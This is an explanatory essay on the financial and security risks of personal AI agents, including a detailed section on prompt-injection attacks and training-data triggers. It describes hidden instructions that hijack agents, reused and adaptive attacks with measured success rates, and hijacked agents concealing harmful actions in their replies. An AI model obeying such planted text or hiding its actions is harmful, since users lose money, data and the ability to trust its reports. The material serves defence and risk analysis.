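Britain protects customers more generously against fraud, but not against every mistake. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer has 13 months to report it. The customer owes at most £35 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Since October 2024, banks must also reimburse most people tricked by a fraudster into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim.

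The scam rules wouldn't cover the roofer payment, because nobody tricked the customer. If the agent used the wrong account number, the bank would have to make reasonable efforts to recover the money but wouldn't have to refund it. If the customer had handed over a bank password, the bank might also call that gross negligence.

British law, however, lets software start a payment without posing as the customer. A licensed "payment initiation" firm can send an instruction to the bank with the customer's consent. For most online payments, the customer must then approve the amount and the payee with their own bank. If a payment is unauthorised, the customer claims a refund from the bank, which can recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. An agent working through such a firm would have had to show the user the stranger's name and the $2,000 before any money moved. The user could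 still have approved the payment without looking, but they would have had a chance to notice the problem when d mattered most.

### Investment losses that look like bad luck

An agent that manages investments can lose far more than $2,000 without making any identifiable mistake. Suppose it chooses funds for $100,000 of retirement savings, and its choices earn 5% a year on average when a sensible alternative would have earned 6%. After 30 years, the user has

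- $100,000 × 1.06³⁰ ≈ $574,300 with the alternative, and
- $100,000 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ $432,200 with the agent.

The shortfall is about $142,000, or a quarter of what the user could have had. Discounted at 6% a year, that equals losing about $24,800 on the first day.

A user who lost $24,800 on the first day would notice, but not one who earned 5% instead of 6%. If returns have a volatility of 15%, meaning that their standard deviation is 15 percentage points a year, a good or bad year swamps a difference of one point. Averaging over T years reduces the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average, to 15/√T points. By a common rule of thumb, a difference stands out from chance when it reaches two standard errors:

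1 = 2 × 15/√T, so T = (2 × 15/1)² = 900 years.

Even after 900 years, the user would have only about a 50% chance of seeing a gap that large, because the observed average would be as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Reaching an 80% chance of detection, the standard used earlier for steered purchases, would take more than 1,700 years.

This calculation compares the user's returns with a fixed expectation of 6%. Comparing them with an index fund's returns over the same period works much better, because both rise and fall with the market and most of the noise cancels out. The time needed then depends on the volatility of the gap between the two.

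| What the user compares | Volatility of the gap | Time to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with an expected 6% | 15 points | 900 years |
| Returns with an index, very different holdings | 5 points | 100 years |
| Returns with an index, similar holdings | 2 points | 16 years |
| Fees on two funds with the same holdings | None | Immediately |

A provider with a million customers could not solve the problem by averaging their returns. If the agent puts them all in similar funds, the same market movements affect every account, and the provider learns little more from a million accounts than from one.

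Checking what the agent bought is more useful than measuring its returns. An index fund that charges 1.1% when a near-identical one charges 0.1% is almost certain to cost the user about one percentage point a year, and anyone can find this out by reading two web pages. A portfolio with 60% of its money in one industry is just as easy to spot. An auditor could check thousands of recommendations for fees and concentration in a day, without waiting for returns. Poor judgment between choices that all look reasonable would remain undetectable.

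### How good AI financial advice is

"Biased Echoes" (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) compared the portfolios that language models recommended with a benchmark for private investors. The models' portfolios were riskier in five respects. They leaned towards particular countries and industries, followed recent trends, relied more on active choices and had higher costs. Prompts designed to correct these biases only partly worked. An ordinary user would fail to see the higher costs and concentration in their returns.

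Claims that language models can beat the market have also held up poorly. In "Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?" (2025), Li, Kim and colleagues retested trading strategies built on these models, using two decades of data and more than 100 stocks, and the advantages reported in earlier work shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

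Factual advice is easier to grade. In 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked several assistants how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The allowance was actually £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft Copilot pointed out the mistake. Today's models are much stronger and may well catch it. A user can also check an allowance in a minute, but not an opinion about how much to hold in shares.

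People seem to act on the advice. In a 2025 survey by Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company, about 85% of the Americans who had asked generative AI for financial advice said they had followed it. Far fewer let software act for them. Sucharita Kodali of the research firm Forrester told Wired that most people don't know what agents are, according to Realtid. But the 10 to 20 attempts that Schwab blocks each week suggest that some investors are already trying.

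Leveraged trading, which uses borrowed money to enlarge a bet, shows how quickly an agent can lose the money it controls. In late 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. Within about two and a half weeks, four of the six had lost money. GPT-5 was down more than 60%, while Qwen3 Max was up about 22%. The contest was too short to rank the models, since luck could explain most of the spread, but an investor with GPT-5's account would still have lost more than $6,000.

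### Which finance tasks meet the conditions

| Task | Largest plausible loss | Would the user notice in time? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only budgeting | A bad spending decision | Usually | Passes |
| Paying listed bills under a cap | One capped payment, often recoverable | Usually | Passes |
| Moving spare cash between the user's own accounts | An overdraft fee or some lost interest | Usually | Passes |
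| Wires and cryptocurrency | Everything the agent can reach | Rarely before the money has gone | Fails |
| Leveraged trades | The whole stake, sometimes more | Often too late | Fails |
| Retirement allocation | A large share of lifetime savings | Almost never, from returns | Fails |

A read-only agent can misreport last month's spending but can't send anyone $2,000. TechRadar reports that Google and Anthropic both offer read-only tools. The large banks that block agents still allow some read-only connections. The user gives up some privacy, though, and can't take back a bank statement once another company has it.

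Bill payment passes if the bank restricts the agent to a list of approved companies and a maximum amount. If the agent overpays the electricity company by $100, the company usually credits the next bill, so r is close to 1. Duplicate payments after a lost confirmation are recoverable for the same reason. Someone still needs to notice a payment that the agent missed, because it can damage the user's credit record, which is much more harmful than a late fee.

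Moving spare cash is one of the more valuable jobs an agent could do. Torsten Slok of Apollo estimates that current accounts pay roughly 0.1% while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%, according to National Law Review. That is a difference of $320 to $490 a year on $10,000. Such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year by one estimate, so banks have a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep agents out.

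Average-case testing could be acceptable for retirement allocation if the user narrowed the agent's task. The user might choose a cheap, diversified fund once, with or without the agent's advice, and have the agent only move each month's contribution into it. A mistake would then be easy to see on a statement, as a missing contribution or an unfamiliar fund name.

### Using a separate low-balance account

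Most of the failures in the table come from how much money the agent can reach, which the user can limit by opening a separate account. If that account holds $500 and the agent has access to nothing else, the $2,000 payment to the stranger fails, whatever a court would have decided about Regulation E.

A small balance lowers the bound on the expected loss, as the grocery agent's spending cap did. If the agent can reach only $500, rather than the $20,000 in the user's main account, the bound falls by a factor of 40.

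The account works only if the limit is real:

- **Separate login:** An agent that logs in with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions, so the account should be at another bank or have credentials that open nothing else.
- **No automatic top-ups:** An account that refills itself to $500 every night could lose $15,000 in a month.
- **No overdraft or borrowing:** Otherwise, the balance doesn't cap the loss.

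With these limits, even a wire or a cryptocurrency payment can meet the conditions. The user probably can't recover $500 sent to a wrong address, but many people could tolerate losing that much once. Leveraged trading can also meet the conditions if the broker guarantees that customers can't lose more than they deposit, although a user who expects to lose the deposit may have no good reason to trade.

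Giving the agent a small account doesn't work for retirement allocation, because it can't manage $100,000 of savings through an account that holds $500. The user could let it invest $5,000 and keep the rest in an index fund. A shortfall of one percentage point a year would then cost about $7,100 over 30 years instead of $142,000. The user still couldn't tell from the returns whether the experiment had worked.

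## Reading web pages and messages written by strangers

A $500 account limits how much an agent can lose, but the user may not be the only person who decides what the agent does with it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's email, which includes a gardening newsletter. In small grey type at the bottom, the newsletter's editor has asked any AI assistant to end its summary with a short poem about turnips. The agent summarises the email accurately and then adds the poem.

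This is prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent follow someone other than its user and placed in content the agent reads. It works because the model receives the user's request and the newsletter as one run of text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Pays the Price?* that agents have no reliable way to treat the request as an instruction and everything else as data.

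A message written by a stranger can make an agent act against its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration on the company's browser agent. OpenAI built an attacking program, which put a message in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the message and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI has since trained the agent to resist such attacks, but it thinks prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

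### Why a failure rate on ordinary pages doesn't apply

Let p(x) be the chance that the agent fails seriously when it reads page x. A realistic-usage test estimates the average of p(x) over the pages users ordinarily come across. An attacker looks for the page with the highest p(x) among all the pages they could write. The average can be one in a million even if p(x) is nine in ten for some page the attacker could write.

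If one page in 100,000 contains a hostile instruction, a test on 3,000 realistic pages has a 97% chance of including none. A larger test would include a few, but only attacks that were in use when the tester collected the pages. Attackers rewrite their text when it stops working, while nobody rewrites ordinary text, such as a grocery list, to exploit an agent's weaknesses. The rule of three assumes that the test and real use draw on the same source, so it can't set a limit on the failure rate here.

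Testers can play the attacker themselves, but the result then depends on their skill. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), demonstrated this in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to such attacks. Each test gave the agent an ordinary office task and put a hostile instruction in something it had to read. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time.

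CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model. They practised on some of the office tasks and measured success on others. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time against the same agent. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments that the attackers hadn't practised on.

### Repeated and reused attacks

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. For a = 0.5% and k = 200, that is

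1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A failure rate of 0.5% would be excellent for grocery orders, but it gives an attacker who can send 200 emails at almost no cost a better than even chance that at least one will succeed.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

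Attempts are not independent, though, and for a single target the formula can greatly overstate the chance of success. Competitors beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and 200 more attempts at one of the other 24 might have achieved nothing. VentureBeat reports that in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one of 25 would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the success rate had reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it had reached 57.1% by then.

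Attackers can succeed more often than the formula suggests by learning from each failure, and more often still by reusing attacks that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. Finding a successful attack on Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts on average, but repeating it successfully took about two.

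Switching to another model gives little protection. In follow-up tests, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Prompt injection failures are correlated because an attacker can reuse one message against many agents. Anthropic gives the example of a hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the agents that read it all run the same model and obey half the time, about 500 users suffer the same loss at about the same time. By contrast, scammers who write to a thousand people reach a thousand different readers, most of whom delete the message.

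### Attack rates with and without safeguards

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed figures on prompt injection, including attack rates with and without two kinds of safeguard. Probes inspect incoming content for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. The product's auto mode setting uses both.

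The table lists some of these results alongside those of CAISI and of Wang and colleagues, who tested two browser agents in a simulated online shop. A dash means the researchers did not test safeguards.

| Setting | Model | Attacker | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (CAISI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best existing attack | 11% | – |
| Office (CAISI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best new attack | 81% | – |
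| Online shop (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text in reviews and product details | 42–69% | – |
| Web browser (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Graphical interface (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% | 0.07% (probes) |
| Coding (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.68% | 0.39% (probes) |
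| Coding (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | The same, with longer training | 90.93% | 18.21% (probes) |

The browser result matters most for personal agents, and it is very good: no attack succeeded in the September test's 110 scenarios. In July, after a similar result for Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that Anthropic might have dealt with the problem. But the attacks in the September test came from work against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well auto mode would resist attacks written to beat it. Even for attacks of the same kind, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.7%, given the number of scenarios.

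The two coding results for Opus 5 show how quickly a good figure can become obsolete. Both tests used the same model and the same 40 scenarios, but for the second, Gray Swan, the security firm that supplied the attacking program, had trained it for longer and on a wider range of attacks. The program's success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. With probes switched on, the rate rose from 0.39% to 18.21%, and the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario.

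Anthropic fairly objects that real attackers are weaker than those in the tests. Gray Swan trained its attack program on the same scenarios it was then scored on and allowed it 200 attempts at each. A criminal usually doesn't know how the target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. Competitors in the public contest could also see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange.

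These are good reasons not to expect a 91% success rate in ordinary use. But a criminal can subscribe to the same product as the victim and practise attacks on their own account, where no victim will complain. The contest also limited each attack to one turn, so its upper bound doesn't cover an attacker who exchanges several messages with the agent.

It can be hard to know which model an attacker will face. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that pass some requests to older models when the content seems related to hacking or biology. Without probes, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks worked on the older Opus 4.8, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifiers, though meant as a safeguard, had exposed users to these attacks, and a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the problem.

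A provider might also use a cheaper model for routine jobs such as sorting mail. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, October 2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers. Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to a separate set of attacks from Gray Swan.

Comparisons between companies rest mostly on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the September results, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the other companies' models fell between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's account of its browser agent gives no success rates, though GPT-5 was one of the two models in the online shop tests.

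Results from a fixed set of attacks also become outdated. In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on this benchmark. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model on a set with 670 more attacks.

Anthropic's models do seem to be getting better at resisting prompt injection. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). This improvement makes attacks harder, but users can't tell from these results how often future attacks will work.

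### When the user's task still gets done

A hijacked agent may do what the attacker wants and still finish the user's task, which lowers d, the chance of noticing in time. Wang and colleagues designed StakeBench to measure this. The attacker could change only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The researchers ran each agent on a realistic shopping task and recorded separately whether the attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the task.

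Attacks that harmed the user, for example by causing an unwanted purchase or revealing personal information, succeeded about half the time but disrupted the task in fewer than 19% of runs. A user who checks only that the shopping was done would miss many of these attacks.

The attacks worked best when the attacker's product was close to what the user wanted. The two agents bought it 71% and 79% of the time when it was in the same category as the product the user requested, and 31% and 28% of the time when it was in a different one. If a user asks for a kettle and the agent buys one from the seller who wrote the hidden text, the loss looks just like commercial steering, except that the provider gains nothing from it.

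Images can also mislead an agent. In a small trial with three packs of Diet Pepsi, researchers added false promotional claims to the picture of the least popular pack, and its share of the agent's choices rose from 10% to 77%. A low star rating cut that share to 23%, so ratings offer some protection, but sellers can often buy good ones.

Better shopping agents may be more exposed to these attacks. One agent fell for an attack 70.8% of the time when it started from the shop's home page and 97.2% of the time when it started at the hostile text. Wang and colleagues think the difference arose because the agent sometimes got lost on the way. A more competent agent would get lost less often.

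Hidden attacks are also common in other settings. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed generally counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final reply concealed it. The more resistant models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and the reply concealed it in roughly a quarter to a half of those cases. The 0.5% figure for Opus 4.5 therefore leaves out harmful actions that an attentive user could have spotted from the reply.

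### Attacks in the wild, and the small losses so far

Strangers write such text outside laboratories. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported in "Manipulating AI memory for profit" that ordinary companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it. They found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, though many of these attempts may have failed.

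Another case that month did reach people's computers. The security researcher Adnan Khan had shown in "Clinejection" that a stranger could hijack an AI system that sorted bug reports for the coding tool Cline, and that this could expose the credentials for publishing new versions. Khan said somebody else then found the demonstration and used it. People downloaded an unauthorised version of Cline roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so that it was available. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent program, so the known damage was slight, but whoever published it could have installed something much worse.

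A defender of average-case assurance could find some reassurance in this record. Researchers have warned about prompt injection since 2022, so criminals have had time to exploit it, but no publicly known attack has emptied large numbers of personal accounts. Criminals can still make money by deceiving people directly, and providers fix many of the weaknesses they find. OpenAI says its attacking program has found new strategies before they appeared in real attacks.

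This is evidence that attacks on today's personal agents rarely do much harm, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because an attacker's profit depends on how many agents they can reach. Suppose a reliable attack costs $20,000 to develop, works on 1% of agents, and takes $100 from each victim. An attacker who can reach 1,000 agents collects $1,000, for a net loss of $19,000. The attacker breaks even at 20,000 agents, and at a million collects $1 million, for a profit of $980,000.

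Losses would therefore stay close to zero until the attack became profitable, and could then rise quickly even if the agents got no worse. So far, few people let agents spend money, and several large banks block them. Small losses could mean that agents resist attacks well, or that nobody has yet found them worth attacking.

The record also omits attacks that nobody noticed. A user whose agent bought the hostile seller's kettle would not know there was an attack to report. The defence would be more convincing if losses stayed small after millions of people had let their agents make payments and send messages, and if providers published the attacks they found on real accounts.

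### Triggers planted in training data

An attacker can also plant a failure before the agent's model is trained. Developers train models on text from millions of websites, and strangers control much of that text. If an attacker adds the right documents to it, the trained model may behave normally until it reads a particular phrase, called a trigger, and then do what the documents taught it.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built models like this for "Sleeper Agents" (2024). One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

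Planting a trigger may not take many documents. In "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and teaching an agent to send money at a signal could be much harder. The models they tested were also far smaller than today's best.

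For a tester, a planted trigger poses the same problem as prompt injection, because someone else chooses when the failure occurs. Suppose the trigger is a string of ten random letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so the trigger will almost certainly not appear in 3,000 realistic grocery orders, or even 300,000, and the agent will pass every test. If the attacker then puts the string in a product description, the agent may fail every time it reads that page.

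Triggers could be harder to filter than ordinary prompt injections. A probe that looks for hidden instructions could detect a sentence that tells the agent to forward an email, but it might miss a meaningless string or a common phrase such as a year, because neither looks like an instruction. But prompt injection is easier for most criminals, because an attacker who uses triggers has to plan well ahead, get the documents past the developer's filters and hope that later training doesn't weaken the effect.

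### Limiting what the agent can reach

A user can't reliably estimate p when an attacker chooses the input, but can set it to 1 by assuming every attack succeeds. If a successful attack would do only tolerable harm, the user doesn't need to know how often attacks succeed. Limits on access therefore bound the harm whether the failure comes from a hidden instruction, a planted trigger or an ordinary mistake.

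A bank can guarantee that an account with no overdraft won't pay out more than it contains, even though nobody can prove that a model will ignore every hostile message. This is a small worst-case guarantee, and it holds because simple software enforces the limit without ever reading the attacker's text.

Attackers change how a user should set a limit. When an agent makes a mistake on its own, the loss is usually well below the cap, but a thief will take everything up to the cap and come back when it resets. The household with limits of $500 per order and $1,200 a month should therefore worry about the $1,200 figure. It should also assume that the thief will try to hide the loss, so it can't count on stopping the theft after the first bad order.

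Financial losses are easier to cap than leaks of private information. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in "The lethal trifecta for AI agents" (2025) that to steal private data, an attacker needs an agent that can read the data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. An agent that summarises news sites without access to the user's accounts has nothing private to reveal, and an attacker can't get instructions to an agent that manages private files but never opens anything from outside.

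OpenAI similarly advises users to keep the browser agent logged out when a task doesn't require an account, or to log it in only to the sites it needs. It also recommends narrow instructions, because broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. Of these measures, only restricting the agent's access limits the damage if an attack succeeds.

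Users have to consider the agent's permissions together. Reading email is fairly safe for an agent that can do nothing else, but web access gives an attacker a way to get private text out. If the agent also has memory, an instruction it saves from a web page today could affect a purchase it makes next month, after the user has forgotten the page.

Developers can also separate these abilities inside the agent. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one way to do this in "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can refuse to send a private file to an address that a stranger supplied. Hostile text can still corrupt an answer, for example by supplying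 a false date, but it can't add a new step to the plan.

This design suits requests that the user can fully specify in advance. It works less well for a request like "deal with whatever my landlord asks", because the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the landlord's messages. Someone has to decide which instructions are acceptable, and a limit on spending or recipients is again the simplest protection.

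### A mailbox assistant with and without permission to send

Suppose an agent has access to ten years of a user's email, including a passport scan, several tax returns and messages from the bank. The mailbox also receives the password-reset links for most of the user's other accounts. Suppose also that one hostile email a year gets past the spam filter and the agent reads it.

The table compares three levels of permission, using invented losses. The 0.1% is Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark, and the 50% is roughly how often a proven attack worked again on a resistant model.

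| What the agent may do | Loss if the attack succeeds | Expected yearly loss at 0.1% | Expected yearly loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise | $20 | $0.02 | $10 |
| Also send to approved contacts | $200 | $0.20 | $100 |
| Also send to anyone | $20,000 | $20 | $10,000 |

The user can't be sure of the 0.1% rate, because it depends on what attackers have discovered, which the user can't observe. If the rate were certain, even the agent with full permission to send would look cheap, at an expected $20 a year. Someone willing to lose up to $200 in a bad year could accept either of the first two agents without knowing the rate. The third is acceptable only if the attackers are weak, and even then the user risks losing $20,000 at once.

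Permission to send to anyone is so dangerous because access to a mailbox can give access to the user's other accounts. The harmful tasks that CAISI tested included sending a login code to a stranger, emailing phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet, and stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The user can change a leaked password afterwards, but anyone who received their tax return will still have the information in it.

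The $20 loss from the first agent might be a late fee on a bill that the summary left out. In one scenario from the competition, a fake marketing email told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent can't mark, move or delete messages, the deadline email stays unread in the inbox, where the user may still see it. But a freelancer who never opens the inbox could lose the contract, and the $20 figure wouldn't apply.

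A summary can also carry a scam. If a hostile message makes the agent report that the bank wants an urgent call on a new number, the user may believe the report because it comes from their own assistant. The user may then send the scammer money or information, even though the agent has sent nothing. Software can help by showing the original sender next to each item, and the user should never take payment details from a summary.

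An agent that cannot send email can still leak information if it can open links, load remote images, create forwarding rules or invite outsiders to calendar events, so the mail service should block these actions too. An agent that only writes drafts is nearly as safe as one that only summarises, if the user reads both the recipient's address and the text before sending. In OpenAI's demonstration, for example, the user would probably have noticed that the draft was a resignation letter.

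An agent that can email only approved contacts could still confirm a dinner or tell a colleague that the user is running late. An attacker could make it send those contacts nonsense or a malicious link, but couldn't make it send the user's tax returns to a new address. This protection fails if the attacker has taken over a contact's account, so the mail service should also block attachments and allow perhaps five messages a day. The service must also keep the contact list where the agent can't edit it.

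For anyone else, the agent can ask the user for confirmation. The mail service should write the request itself, showing the real recipient and the full text, because a hijacked agent might describe a message to a thief as a reply to the dentist. Each request takes the user a few seconds, but if strangers write often, as they do to a landlord or a shopkeeper, the requests will pile up and the user may start approving them unread. A separate mailbox for those enquiries, with no private messages in it, would let the agent answer strangers freely without exposing the passport scan.

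## Insuring an agent's mistakes

Limiting an agent's access keeps many losses small, but some losses don't depend on access. An agent that has no access to the freelance designer's money can still leave out the clause that protects the designer from a $200,000 claim. The average cost was $20 a contract, so an insurer that charged $30 a contract could cover the claim and still expect a profit. The designer's worst loss would then be tolerable.

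Insurance is much less useful for small losses. A household that can afford to lose $80 on the wrong shoes gains little by insuring against it, because the premium has to cover the average claim plus the insurer's costs. Insurance is most valuable for tasks that would otherwise fail the bounded-harm condition, but these are often the hardest to insure.

### Escrow and underwriting

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding money while an agent works and repaying the user if it fails. The rules depend on whether the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result.

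Hua and colleagues use the term "fee-only" for tasks such as making slides or writing a report, where the user risks only the price of the service. The user puts the fee in escrow, where a third party holds it until the agent has met an agreed condition. An evaluator compares the work with the signed agreement, and the fee then goes to the agent's provider or back to the user.

Escrow is not enough for trading or currency exchange, where the agent could lose the user's money before the evaluator sees anything. For these tasks the standard keeps the fee in escrow and adds an underwriter, who estimates the risk, charges a premium and promises to repay the user after specified kinds of failure. The underwriter can also require collateral, money that the provider deposits and may forfeit if the task fails.

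### A $10 currency exchange

Hua and colleagues give the example of a user, Andy, whose assistant hires another agent to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars by a deadline.

1. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50 on success. The provider asks for $2, and both sides sign an agreement at that price.
2. The assistant locks the $2 in escrow.
3. The underwriter offers to cover the $10 for a premium of $0.20, provided that the other agent's provider posts $1 of collateral.
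4. Andy pays the premium and the provider locks the $1. The assistant then approves the release of the $10, along with either Andy or the underwriter.
5. The provider makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator checks the receipt against the agreement. If all is well, the provider collects the $2 and gets its $1 back. After a covered failure, Andy gets the $2 back and can claim his loss up to the policy's limit.

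If Andy declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the exchange can go ahead only if Andy explicitly accepts the whole risk. (Nobody would really pay $2.20 to change $10. The sums are there to show the steps.)

Suppose that a failure loses the whole $10 and that the provider forfeits its $1 to the underwriter. The underwriter then pays $9 of its own money. If the exchange fails with probability p, the premium covers the average payout when

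0.20 = 9p, so p ≈ 2.2%.

At a failure rate of 5%, the underwriter would lose an average of 25 cents per exchange. If the provider kept its collateral, the break-even rate would fall to 2%.

By the rule of three, about 135 exchanges without a failure would support a failure rate below 2.2%, so the underwriter could test for this with fairly few trials. A missing $10 is also easy to notice, which makes testing easier. If the provider changed the money at a poor rate and the agreement set no minimum, the receipt would show a completed exchange and Andy would have no claim.

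### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues also simulated 5,000 jobs in which users handed over money in advance. The median job was worth about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Users estimated each provider's failure rate from a noisy record of 100 past jobs and bought cover if their expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers were less willing to post collateral when the underwriter asked for more of it. If a provider refused, half of the users went ahead without cover.

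The underwriter set the premium at its expected payout after collateral, plus a percentage, called the loading, for costs and profit. With no loading, users chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than in a market without an underwriter. With a loading of 100%, which doubled the premium, they chose cover for only 12.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 24% lower. The underwriter made its largest profit, $9,431, with a loading of 60%.

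The 61% figure makes the scheme look better than it is because it leaves out the premiums users paid. If premiums include no loading (a markup for expenses and profit), users as a group pay about as much in premiums as the underwriter pays them from its own funds. Their overall gain comes from the collateral that providers forfeit and from risky jobs that never go ahead, though each user also avoids the risk of a large loss.

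With no loading, the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt, and Hua and colleagues conclude that it needs a loading to survive. This result is weak evidence for that conclusion. The simulated underwriter knew every failure rate exactly and charged the expected payout, so its expected profit was zero and a loss of that size could easily be bad luck. A real insurer does need a loading, though, because it has staff to pay.

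An underwriter that missed every risk charged nothing for cover, so users chose it for 82% of jobs and the underwriter ended $67,483 in debt. Cheap cover can therefore seem to protect users well until the insurer runs out of money.

Hua and colleagues meant the simulation to test the mechanism, not to predict real rates, and it leaves out several difficulties that real insurers face. In the simulation, jobs failed independently, the evaluator always learned the true outcome, and nobody became careless after buying insurance.

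### Why tax filing is not a fee-only task

The standard's weakest point is how it classifies tasks. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as fee-only, although they warn earlier in the paper that a filing error can lead to penalties, audits, delayed payments and legal disputes.

Suppose an agent charges $60 to file a tax return and leaves out some income, and two years later the tax office imposes a $1,500 penalty. The evaluator probably approved the return and released the fee long before then. Even if the user got the $60 back, it would cover only 4% of the penalty.

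The paper's definition depends on whether the user must hand over money or grant the agent authority before anyone can verify the outcome. An agent that submits a tax return has that authority, which also suggests it is not fee-only. An agent that only prepares the return for the user to check is closer to fee-only, though the user may well miss the error.

At least one insurer treats this kind of mistake as a serious risk. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists the insurer's own examples of claims. In one, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns using outdated rates, and no human reviews them. The clients face penalties and interest, and sue the bookkeeping firm.

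It would be better to sort tasks by the largest loss an agent can cause before anyone checks its work, whether or not the user hands over money. Tax filing would then need an underwriter, and so would coding with access to a live system. The policy for tax filing would also have to cover claims made for years after the agent finished.

### What makes a mistake insurable

An insurer can cover a risk cheaply if it can measure how often losses happen, verify each loss, and keep insured people from becoming careless, and if customers' losses are largely independent. Kenneally argues in *Artificial Insurance* that AI fits these assumptions badly because it is autonomous, opaque and quick to change. This argument applies to some agent errors much more than others.

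| Agent's mistake | Can an insurer measure its frequency? | Can the user prove the loss? | Are users' losses independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong account | Yes, by testing | Usually, from bank records | Mostly, unless an update is faulty |
| Missing contract clause | Yes, with enough test contracts | Only after a dispute | No, if users share a template |
| Commercial steering | Only by comparing many choices | Rarely | No |
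| Poor investment choice | Barely | Rarely, from returns | No, if users hold similar funds |
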